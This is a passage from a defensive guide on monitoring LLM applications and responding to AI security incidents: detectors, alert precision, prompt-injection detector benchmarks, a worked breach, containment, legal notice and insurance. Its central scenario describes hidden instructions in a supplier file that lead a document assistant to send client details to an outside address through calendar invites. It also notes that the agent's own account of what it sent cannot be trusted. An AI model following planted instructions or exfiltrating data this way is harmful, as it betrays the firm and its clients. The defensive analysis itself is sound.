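An analyst who needs the text should have to file a request with a case number, a reason, a user code and a range of dates. A second person, such as the data-protection officer, approves the request, and the system opens only those records for a limited time, such as 48 hours. To learn the employee's name, the analyst must send a separate request to whoever holds the key. In an investigation of a leaked file, the analyst may be able to rule out several users without learning who they are.

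The system should record who opened which records, when, for which case, who approved it, and whether the reader exported a copy. These entries should be stored where readers can't edit them, and someone outside the security team should compare them with the approved requests every month. The same rules should apply to administrators who can open conversations through the provider's website, and to any model that the firm uses to search or summarise the archive. Otherwise the model could reveal colleagues' chats, just as the document assistant revealed salaries.

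## Turning records into alerts

Nobody at the example firm has time to read the records of 10,000 exchanges a day, so even if the records are perfect, the firm could first learn of a theft from its bank statement. It needs detectors, programs that check records as they arrive and flag any that match a rule. The firm can choose whether a flagged record triggers an alert to a named person, goes on a list for later review, or stops the exchange.

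### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Text of prompts, responses and tool calls | The text contains something shaped like an API key or account number, or a planted marker | The matching string and where it was | Order numbers look like account numbers, and a password can look like any word |
| Volume | Requests and cost per user or key | Today's total is far above the usual one | The key, its total and its usual total | A large but legitimate job raises a false alert, and a slow theft raises none |
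| Sequence | An agent's tool calls, in order | The agent reads a confidential file and then sends a message outside the firm | The run and the steps concerned | Harmless tasks often need the same steps |
| Text classifier | One prompt, document or response | A model trained on labelled examples gives the text a score above a threshold | A score, usually from 0 to 1 | Harmless text resembles an attack, or an attack resembles nothing in the training examples |

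Searching for fixed patterns takes little computing power and is easy to explain. Many API keys begin with the same few letters, so a short search expression finds them. Card numbers include a check digit calculated from the other digits, and testing it removes about 90% of chance matches. Most firms' order and customer numbers have no check digit, so this test doesn't work for them.

A planted marker, also called a canary token, is a made-up string that the firm puts where nobody has a reason to copy it, such as in the record of an invented customer. Harmless traffic almost never contains the string, so nearly every match deserves attention, but a thief who doesn't take that record won't trigger an alert. *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, part of an early draft standard for applications built on language models, requires alerts on such markers.

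Sequence rules can give very different results with different models. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a test of a rule that, in practice, flagged any agent that looked something up in its saved memory before sending a message. The test covered 13 models, and the sessions contained only harmless facts such as meeting times. The rule flagged 76% to 100% of sessions with some models and none with others, because some models habitually check their memory before sending a message. A firm that switches models should therefore retest its sequence rules.

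With a text classifier, the firm chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Sobolik's *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data* describes a variant that compares the meaning of each prompt with known attacks. Sobolik writes for Datadog, which sells this check, and gives no figures on how well it works.

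### A volume rule for one key

A firm whose key normally costs $6 a day, like the one in the $82,000 theft, could set an alert for when a day's spending passes $30. If a thief spent $82,000 at an even rate over 48 hours, or about $28 a minute, the alert would fire in about a minute. A firm that relied on a daily bill might not find out until 24 hours into the theft, when the thief would have spent about $41,000.

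The alert is this fast only if a program adds up the cost of each request as it happens. The firm's gateway can do that for requests that pass through it. But a thief with the provider's key can contact the provider directly, and then the firm depends on the provider's figures.

Those figures can be out of date. AWS updates the data behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and 12 hours of this theft would cost $20,500. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that in August 2025 developers found Google's billing dashboard up to 48 hours behind, which would be long enough for the thief to spend the whole $82,000.

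Google now uses faster estimates for its spend caps, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. Google Cloud emails a warning to billing administrators and project owners at 50%, 80% and 100% of a monthly cap. The customer can't change these levels or the recipients, so a security analyst may never see the email. The percentages don't measure how fast the key is spending. If the firm caps its $6-a-day key at $300 a month, the 50% warning arrives on about the 25th of every normal month, and people learn to ignore it. Google Cloud also offers a separate view that flags sudden cost increases early, which is closer to what the firm needs.

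Each key should have its own threshold, because an extra $30 would go unnoticed in an account that spends $600 a day. A sensible starting point is somewhat above the key's highest legitimate daily spend in recent months. Even then, false alerts add up across keys. If the firm has 20 keys and each passes its threshold for an innocent reason one day in 100, it gets a false alert about every five days.

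A thief could spend $23 a day on top of the usual $6 without reaching $30, which would cost the firm about $690 a month. An alert on the weekly total would catch this. The key normally costs $42 a week, so with a limit of $70 over any seven days, the alert would fire on the second day of the theft.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the firm runs a text classifier on all 10,000 exchanges a day, one of which is harmful. The classifier detects 90% of harmful exchanges. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, is 1%. On an average day it produces 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999). Its precision, the share of alerts that are real problems, is just under 1% (0.9 out of 100.9).

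In general, if *p* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *d* × *p* ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. Perfect detection would raise the number of true alerts only from 0.9 to 1 a day, and precision would still be about 1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the 9,999 harmless exchanges must produce only 0.9 false alerts a day, a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

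Security researchers have long known about this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with applying it to the detection of computer intruders in 2000. The problem still surprises people who build detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a project to find malicious commands that produced many more false positives than the developers had expected, which they later traced to the base rate.

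One harmful exchange a day may also be too high an estimate for a firm with 400 staff. If there is only one a week, the classifier still produces about 700 false alerts that week, and its precision falls to 0.13%.

#### Adding another check

A second check on the flagged exchanges can remove most of the false alerts. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, true alerts fall from 0.9 to 0.855 a day and false ones from 100 to 2. Precision rises from under 1% to about 30%, and the firm has fewer than three alerts a day to investigate, but it misses one more harmful exchange about every 22 days.

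This calculation assumes that the checks err independently. Suppose both are text classifiers, and 30 of the 100 false alerts come from security staff who were writing about attacks. If the same vocabulary also triggers the second classifier, it keeps all 30, plus 2% of the other 70. That leaves about 31 false alerts a day and a precision of only 2.7%.

A better second check uses different evidence. If the classifier flags a supplier's contract, for example, the firm can look in the tool log for an unusual action by the agent that read it. The 2% figure also has to come from a test on exchanges that the first detector flagged, because a test on ordinary traffic would have contained very few of the 30 difficult cases.

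The firm can also check fewer exchanges. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who type questions to a chatbot are unlikely to attack themselves with a prompt injection. If 4,000 of the firm's daily exchanges are plain chats, leaving them out cuts the false alerts from 100 to 60. The firm should still check chats where an employee has pasted in outside text.

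### Tests of prompt-injection detectors

Jacob and colleagues measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the example above. Their detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their test, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier detector. They had trained theirs on data from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. If the example firm got the same results, it would have about ten false alerts and 0.65 true ones a day, a precision of 6%.

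Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors inside an agent, where they read the results of tool calls. To get results that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without an attacker or a language model. AgentDojo includes banking, travel and office tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then added attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled as injected every result that changed. A third test, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

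The table shows five of the 15 detectors. The false positives were measured at each detector's normal threshold. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Injections caught: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
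| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who had seen only the BIPIA results would have chosen PIGuard, which catches almost no attacks on AgentDojo. PIGuard also gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a new password. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, but none of the attacks used in the main test. The data also included many of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught those no more often than attacks that weren't in the data. Horizon-Labs had trained its detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the three tests' attacks in that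 data.

Small error rates add up in an agent because one task produces several results. AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 results on average, so a detector that wrongly flags 30% of results could be expected to stop about 71% of tasks. For ProtectAI v2, the measured figure was 69%. The same detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, so the firm would not have found this problem by testing it on emails.

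Liu's detection rates are probably too high for real use. The attacks came from fixed templates, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the detector, and Liu set each threshold using the same harmless items as in the test. The zeros in the table are also less certain than they look. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless results, but a detector with a true false positive rate of almost 0.9% would do that about one time in 20. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.009%, the firm would need about 33,000 harmless exchanges without a false alert, which it could collect from its own traffic in four days.

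Harmless prompts about security can be especially likely to raise false alerts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 (a score that combines precision and the detection rate) still flagged about a third of them. None of the three detectors they trained could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of these prompts, at any threshold. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so ordinary staff would trigger far fewer false alerts, but the firm's own security team might trigger many.

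Individual words can also cause false alerts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts in which the guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of those with one word typical of attacks and 10.62% of those with three. Another guard model flagged none, so a detector can avoid this error.

Much better figures usually come from easier tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a detector with 98.49% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%, but the 465 test records came from the same collection as the detector's training data. Even a rate of 0.5% would give the example firm 50 false alerts a day. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that overall accuracy can hide that a detector is unsuitable for real use, and that tests should measure detection at low false positive rates.

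### Tests of other detectors

Detectors for personal data both miss real items and flag harmless ones. *REDACT* (2026) compares language models with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, against 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which is among today's strongest models. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio found up to 78% of the personal data in maths lessons, but about three out of four of its flags were wrong, because it mistook ordinary numbers for identifiers. The numbers in a firm's invoices could well cause the same false alarms.

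*SafeGPT* (2026) reports a test on synthetic business prompts from healthcare, finance and other fields. The detector caught 68.2% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged 78.6% of the safe ones. Only 40.5% of its alerts were correct, compared with 51.7% for a simpler detector that used only fixed patterns. The percentages imply a test of about 50 prompts, 22 unsafe and 28 safe. A smaller share of alerts would be correct where unsafe prompts are rarer. If an organisation had 10,000 exchanges a day and one was harmful, the same detector would produce about 7,900 false alerts a day.

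*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) tested how well 25 language models find leaked credentials and other secrets in 300 invented snippets of text, 200 of them with sensitive content. Many models found at least one sensitive item in a snippet but struggled to find them all. One item is enough to raise an alert, but a model that redacts text must find every one. *SecretSifter* (2026), which presents a tool for finding credentials in web traffic, warns that its detection figures come from one organisation's applications, and that the author built the tool already knowing which types of credential those applications used. Other firms should expect different results and test such tools on their own records.

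Misuse detectors flag requests for harmful help, such as an employee asking for malicious code. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them. One of the better ones, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At that rate, the example firm would get about 900 false alerts a day, though its employees' questions are probably easier to classify than the test prompts.

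In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors to recognise agent sessions in which an attacker had tampered with tool calls or their results. Zavrak measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that used only metadata, such as tool names and result lengths, reached about 0.64, while those that also used the text reached 0.89 to 0.975. The firm should therefore run this second kind of detector before it deletes the text, since the metadata it keeps for 24 months is little use for detecting these attacks.

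The best detector in Zavrak's main test caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. At that rate, a firm with 500 harmless agent runs a day would get about 35 false alerts daily. On a more varied set of sessions, the detectors caught only 60% to 65% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 21% to 31% of harmless ones.

Zavrak also found that a common way of testing can inflate scores. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, the metadata detector scored 0.898 instead of 0.640, because it had learned which tools belong to which task. A buyer should ask the seller whether the test used tasks that were not in the training data.

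Detectors also go out of date as attackers change their methods. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the guard model of Sangfor, a security company where several of them work. Updating it for a new threat took 40 to 90 hours by hand and 16 to 24 hours with a partly automated process. A firm that buys a detector should ask how often the seller updates it and repeat its own tests after each update.

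### Results from live traffic

Nearly all these figures come from benchmarks, but in *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) report results from live traffic at Uber, where most of them work. Their detector checks every request to a customer-facing agent and every final reply against a list of things the agent is supposed to do, so a ride-booking assistant can refuse to give medical advice. In production, it blocked fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and allowed fewer than 2% of those it should have stopped.

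On Uber's own benchmark of about 2,000 messages, the rates were 3.6% and 4.7%. The detector recognised 57.3% of requests outside the agent's purpose when given only a general description of the agent, and 93.5% when given a refined list of permitted tasks. With only a list of forbidden requests, it recognised 14.5%, since nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do.

The production figures are encouraging, but Pal and colleagues don't give the number of interactions behind them. At the example firm, "below 1%" could mean up to 100 wrongly blocked exchanges a day. Their tests also leave out instructions hidden in documents, which are the main danger for the firm's document assistant. The method should suit an agent with a narrow purpose better than a general chat assistant, because a general assistant's legitimate uses are almost as hard to list as its forbidden ones.

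### Blocking or alerting

A false block stops somebody's work, while a false alert takes an analyst a few minutes to check. Uber, for example, selected a model that let through 15% of test attacks, although one of the alternatives let through only 7%. That alternative rejected between 7% and 15% of legitimate requests, compared with at most 1% for the selected model.

Blocking makes sense when the rule is rarely wrong and the harm would be immediate or permanent. For example, the firm can block any tool call that contains a planted marker. If an employee pastes an API key into a prompt, software can replace the key with asterisks and let the rest through, so even a false match does little damage. For a classifier with a precision of 1%, an alert or a list for later review is better.

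A blocking detector must also be fast, because the user is waiting. Uber aims for 90% of checks to take less than a tenth of a second. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can raise an alert afterwards but can't prevent the action.

The firm can first run a new rule in shadow mode, in which the detector records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Uber runs each new version of its detector this way and compares the decisions with those of the version in use. A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong, so Uber also has a stronger model judge examples from live traffic without seeing the detector's decisions. Independent reviewers then check the cases where that model and the detector disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

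### Severity and alert fatigue

People who receive many false alerts start to dismiss them unread, which security staff call alert fatigue. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 100 alerts a day take almost 17 hours, a full day's work for two analysts. About one in 112 alerts is real. The second check described above reduces the work to half an hour a day.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* takes the opposite view, that too many false positives are better than missed attacks, provided analysts are available to review the alerts. This may be right for a large company with a security team on every shift. The example firm has no such team, and its analysts' attention is limited. In Anthropic's experiment with approval requests, a task similar to reviewing security alerts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on.

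The firm should set an alert's severity by how much damage a delay could do. A classifier's score is a poor guide to this because it measures how closely the text resembles an attack, not what the agent can access. In the illustrative table below, "Time allowed" is how soon somebody must start to investigate.

| Trigger | Severity | Owner | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key passes its daily cost threshold | Critical | Security analyst on duty | 15 minutes, day or night |
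| A planted marker appears in a prompt, response or tool call | Critical | Security analyst on duty | 15 minutes, day or night |
| Somebody switches off or redirects logging, or an application's records stop arriving | Critical | Security analyst on duty | 30 minutes, day or night |
| An agent attempts to delete live data without approval | High | Head of development | 1 hour |
| The classifier flags a document, and the agent that read it then does something new | High | Security analyst on duty | 1 hour |
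| A working password or API key appears in a prompt | High | Owner of the application concerned | 4 hours |
| Personal data or account numbers appear in text leaving the firm | Medium | Data-protection officer | 1 working day |
| A key passes its weekly cost limit but not its daily one | Medium | Owner of the application concerned | 1 working day |
| The classifier flags a text and nothing else is unusual | Low | Security analyst | Weekly review of a sample |

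The alert about the $6 key has to wake somebody up. At $28 a minute, the firm loses about $430 if someone responds after 15 minutes, and $17,000 if an email sits unread for ten hours until morning. A firm with 400 staff may have to pay an outside service to cover the nights. The classifier's 100 daily flags alert staff only when an unusual action follows, so the firm can use them without spending 17 hours a day on them.

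Each alert needs one owner. If it goes to a shared mailbox, everyone who reads it can assume a colleague is dealing with it. The firm should also count how many alerts of each type turn out to be real, and change or drop a rule that has produced hundreds of false alerts and no true ones.

### Testing with planted events

Attacks are too rare for the firm to learn its detection rate by waiting for them. Checking a random sample of the exchanges the classifier did not flag won't help much either. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 exchanges a day. If one in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses a tenth of those, it misses one every ten days. An analyst who read 200 unflagged exchanges a day would find a harmful one about every 500 days.

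Planted events solve this problem. A tester places a harmless imitation of an attack in the system and records whether an alert arrives, how long it takes, and whether the alert's owner responds in time. The tester could send a burst of cheap requests with a test key that has a very low alert threshold, or put a fake password into a prompt. To test the document assistant, the tester could add a contract with a hidden instruction to write a harmless word in a test calendar.

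The analyst on duty should not know about the test beforehand, but one manager should, so that nobody shuts down a live system because of it. The firm should also mark planted events in the log, or they will distort its count of real alerts.

A few tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the detectors catch 18 of 20 planted events, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The tests also cover only attacks the tester has thought of. They are much better at finding broken connections, such as an alert that still goes to an employee who left in March.

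## Responding to an alert

An alert only helps if the person who receives it can stop the damage. Suppose that at 14:02 on a Tuesday, an account manager at the example firm asks the document assistant to compare a supplier's new price list with last year's and put the date of the increase in the shared calendar. The supplier's file contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any assistant that reads it to look up the firm's clients, copy their details into calendar entries, and invite a guest at an outside email address.

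The account manager is allowed to open the client list, so the assistant can too. It saves two calendar entries listing 20 clients each, and the calendar program emails both to the guest. When the assistant tries to save a third batch, which includes a fake customer the firm planted as a marker, a filter blocks the tool call at 14:03 and alerts the analyst on duty. The firm requires approval before an agent sends a file externally, but nobody had thought of a calendar invitation as a way to send data.

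### The first half hour

The analyst opens the alert at 14:08 and starts triage, which means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and what to do first. A planted marker in a tool call is almost never a false alarm. The metadata shows that the run is still active and that its token can create calendar entries, so the analyst revokes the token at 14:11. A minute later, the calendar rejects the assistant's next request. The analyst did not need to read the conversation to revoke the token. Reading it requires the data-protection officer's approval, which arrives at 14:20.

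The analyst confirms from the calendar's log that two invitations went out, then searches the retrieval records for the price list. Six runs have read it since it arrived on Friday, including the one that raised the alert. In four of the others, the assistant did not act on the hidden text. In the fifth, on Monday, it emailed 15 more clients' details to the same address, and no alert fired because the invented customer wasn't among them. By 14:31 the firm knows that it has lost data on 55 clients.

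In an ordinary breach, the analyst would look for a stolen password or malicious software, but that search would find nothing here because every login was genuine. There may not be an attacker, as when the assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Responding to AI Incidents* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and AI malfunctions. It also quotes a 2025 guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, which found no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. If a firm's response plan starts only on evidence of an intruder, staff may lose an hour debating whether it applies. It would be simpler to start the plan whenever an agent does something harmful that nobody authorised.

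The analyst should not rely on asking the assistant what it sent. It might give the wrong number of clients, and the question would add new text to a conversation that the firm needs as evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

### Ways to stop the agent

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
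|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credential | Every action that uses the credential | Other credentials, and copies of the token that a service still accepts | Other work that uses the same credential fails |
| Disable one tool | One kind of action, for all users | The same harm through another tool | Staff do that step by hand |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Faults that a recent change introduced | Faults that the earlier version shares | The firm loses recent improvements |
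| Stop the whole service | Every new request | Tool calls already in a queue, unless the firm cancels them | All users lose the service |

Suppose the assistant answers 250 questions an hour, and 5% of them also need a calendar entry. If the firm disables only the calendar tool for four hours, staff make 50 entries by hand. At two minutes each and $50 an hour, this takes 100 minutes and costs about $83. If the firm stops the whole assistant, staff have to look up 1,000 answers themselves. At five minutes each, this takes about 83 hours and costs about $4,200. Some staff may also paste contracts into personal chatbot accounts, which could cause another leak.

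Still, $4,200 is not much compared with the cost of losing a database. An analyst who can't tell which tool or credential is involved should stop everything and restore the harmless parts later. Rolling back the assistant would not help here, because last month's version could also invite outside guests.

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, suggests containment steps that include disabling tools for an agent and quarantining the source for a system that retrieves documents. The document assistant needs both. The framework's sample procedure for prompt injection is weaker. If the instruction came from a retrieved document, the procedure filters or re-ranks the retrieved text and then alerts the security team. The firm also has to end any run that has already taken in the price list, because removing the list from the search index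 doesn't remove its text from that conversation.

Someone needs the authority to take these steps. In the coalition's sample division of roles, an engineer takes a model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and legal staff advise. A firm with 400 staff may not be able to reach any of them at two in the morning. It could let the analyst on duty revoke any agent's credential without approval, and require a manager's consent only to stop a whole service for longer than, say, an hour.

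### Preserving the evidence

The coalition recommends making forensic copies before containment. This is good advice for containment steps that destroy evidence, such as resetting an agent's memory or purging its conversation history, both of which the framework lists for systems with memory. But the analyst was right to revoke the token first and copy afterwards, because revoking a token erases nothing and the assistant was sending 20 clients' details at a time.

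Deleting the calendar entries would be a mistake. The calendar might send the guest a cancellation, which would warn the attacker, and the guest would still have the original emails. The analyst hides the entries from staff instead, and then copies whatever could disappear soonest:

- the run itself, including any text that the software has not yet written to the log
- the price list with its hidden text, and the address from which the firm received it
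- the calendar and mail logs, which record what left the firm
- the firm's own records of all six runs, by pausing their routine deletion

The firm also asks the model provider in writing to preserve its records.

If the assistant had read the hidden text on a web page instead, only a saved copy would prove what the text was. Trout and colleagues point out that such content is outside the policyholder's control and may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

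Running the same request again won't establish what happened, since the assistant followed the hidden text in only two of six runs. The coalition therefore wants investigators to have the raw outputs as well as the prompts. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report in which the insurer AXA XL and the incident-response company S-RM warn that organisations without records of prompts, responses and tool calls investigate AI incidents with less confidence than ordinary ones. Both companies sell services in this field, but the example supports their warning, because the firm would not have found Monday's leak without the retrieval records.

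### Whom to tell, and when

Several deadlines start on the first afternoon, and they don't all start from the same event.

| Recipient | Deadline | At the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Set by the policy, often "as soon as practicable" | A call at 14:50, before hiring anyone |
| EU data-protection authority | 72 hours after the firm becomes aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Friday, 14:31 |
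| People whose data leaked | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | Depends on what the client list contains |
| American states | Varies by state and type of data | Lawyers check where the clients live |
| U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after a listed company decides that the incident is material | Only if the firm is listed |
| Business clients | Set by each contract | Lawyers check the contracts of all 55 |
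| Model provider | No general legal deadline | The same day, before its logs expire |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Article 33 of the GDPR and runs from when the firm becomes aware of the breach. European regulators treat a firm as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Here, that was when the logs confirmed the leak. If the firm doesn't have all the details by Friday, it can report what it knows and add the rest later. If it holds some of the data on a client's behalf, it must also tell that client without undue delay. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, so these duties apply even though nobody broke in.

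The European Commission has proposed extending this 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU institutions will negotiate next. No obligation had changed as of early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), so the firm should still plan for 72 hours.

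Under a rule adopted in 2023, the SEC's period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that an accident can count as a cybersecurity incident. A leak of 55 clients' contact details would seldom be material, but the loss of a production database might be.

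Some firms have further reporting duties. The EU's NIS2 rules require firms in certain essential and important sectors to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and banks and insurers have separate rules. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The document assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The coalition's framework names many of these regimes and advises firms to consult lawyers about them, which is best done before an incident.

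### Notice to the insurer

Many cyber insurers run a 24-hour hotline. According to Trout and colleagues, the insurer brings in a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who calls on investigators and public-relations consultants from a list the insurer has already approved, at rates it has already negotiated. For the example firm, this is much quicker than finding its own experts after an alert.

The firm can lose money if it hires investigators before calling its insurer, because many policies pay response costs only if the insurer agreed to them. Suppose the firm hires its own investigators for 80 hours at $600 an hour, a total of $48,000, and the insurer's approved firms charge $400 an hour. The insurer might pay only $32,000, or nothing if the policy requires written consent. Some policies allow emergency spending in the first day or two. The analyst doesn't need anyone's consent to revoke a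 token, and should never wait for the insurer before doing so.

In many American states, an insurer can refuse a claim for late notice only if it shows that the delay harmed it. But liability cover in cyber policies usually applies to claims made against the policyholder during the policy year, and some policies also require the policyholder to report those claims in that year or shortly afterwards. Courts often enforce that deadline strictly.

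Suppose the firm's policy ends on December 31 and requires claims to be reported by then. On December 20 a client demands compensation for a leak, and the firm reports the claim on January 10. The old policy may not pay because the report came too late, and the new one may not pay because the firm already knew of the claim when the policy began. The firm can often avoid this by notifying the insurer of the leak itself in December, before any client complains, so that later claims count under the old policy. It should also avoid promising clients compensation, because policies commonly forbid admitting liability without the insurer's consent. Even then, the policy may not cover this kind of leak.

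The insurer's approved experts may not know how to contain an agent. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work in insurance, describe this expertise as "nascent" and recommend that insurers add AI specialists to their approved lists. A firm that knows a suitable specialist can ask the insurer to approve them before an incident.

### Bringing the assistant back

The firm needs to test its repair before restoring the assistant, and a few clean runs are weak evidence that it worked. Suppose the firm rewrites the assistant's instructions, but the assistant still follows the hidden text in 5% of runs. Ten test runs would all be clean about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The firm needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. It should do them in a test system with an invented client list.

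A limit in ordinary software is much easier to test. If the calendar tool refuses every guest outside the firm, a few attempts with different kinds of address should be enough, because the refusal doesn't depend on what the model writes. The firm should add this limit first.

The coalition recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at the main stages. On Wednesday, the example firm lets the assistant answer questions again, but with the calendar tool disabled and the price list removed from the index. The following Monday, it restores the calendar tool, which now blocks outside guests and saves an entry only after the employee confirms it.

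The coalition also advises holding a review within one to two weeks to look for faults in the system, not for someone to blame. Trout and colleagues want such reviews to cover three kinds of cause. In this case, the calendar tool accepted outside guests (a system factor), a supplier's file contained a hidden instruction (a contextual factor), and the model treated the file's text as a command (what they call a cognitive error). They would also have the review examine the organisation's own decisions, such as who connected the calendar and whether anyone tested it.

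A frank review can hurt the firm in court if a client uses it as evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this leads firms to hide their findings, and suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim. This would give policyholders a reason to investigate properly, but it would not stop a client's lawyers from using the report. Before anyone starts writing, the firm should ask its lawyers how to run the review.

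### Measuring how long a stop takes

Many organisations seem not to know how quickly they could stop an agent. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 professionals how soon they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. In Europe, ISACA (2026) found that 59% did not know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour. According to ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly.

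All these times are estimates, and ISACA, which sells AI security training, did not measure any of them. Some of the 56% may be auditors who would never stop a system themselves but have a colleague who knows how. But estimates from people who have never tried to stop a system are weak evidence too, so the 32% needs a closer look.

The coalition recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and separate technical drills to measure how quickly the firm responds. CISA used two tabletop exercises to refine its own playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. Staff may discover in a tabletop exercise that nobody knows who is allowed to stop the assistant, but they would have to test the system to find out that the calendar still accepts a revoked token.

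For a technical drill, the firm gives a test agent its own credential and has it write one harmless word to a test calendar every second. A tester plants a marker to trigger the alert, and the analyst on duty has to stop the agent. The revocation time runs from the planted event to the last successful write. It might break down like this:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The alert reaches the analyst | 20 seconds |
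| The analyst opens it | 6 minutes |
| The analyst finds and revokes the right credential | 4 minutes |
| The calendar stops accepting the token | 10 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes 20 seconds |

Without the drill, the analyst would probably have recorded the incident as over after about ten minutes. The last stage can happen if the calendar relies on an old permission check. The firm could fix this by using shorter-lived tokens or checking permissions again at every request.

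One drill isn't enough, since most of the variation in response time comes from people. If five drills take 9, 11, 12, 20 and 47 minutes, the median is 12 minutes, but the slowest, perhaps run at night, matters more for planning. An agent that sends out 20 client records every 30 seconds would send 480 in 12 minutes and 1,880 in 47. The firm should keep each drill's logs so that it can prove the times to someone outside the firm.

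Revoking access quickly helps only with harm that is still happening. PocketOS's agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds, before anyone could have opened an alert.

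## How cyber-insurance questionnaires work and whether they improve security

The example firm's cyber policy is due for renewal, so an underwriter has to judge how well the firm protects itself. The underwriter will probably never visit, and most of the information comes from a form that the firm fills in.

### From application to policy

The firm usually applies through a broker, who sends its answers to several insurers. The number of security questions varies widely. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 forms and counted an average of 26 security questions per form. A few had fewer than five, and one from the insurer AXIS had 168.

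The insurer may also run an outside scan, in which a program checks the firm's internet-facing systems for weaknesses such as out-of-date software. If an answer or the scan worries the underwriter, the insurer follows up with a phone call, a request for documents or sometimes an audit. Adriko and Nurse point out that a small firm's premium may not justify the cost of this follow-up, so the insurer may rely on the form alone.

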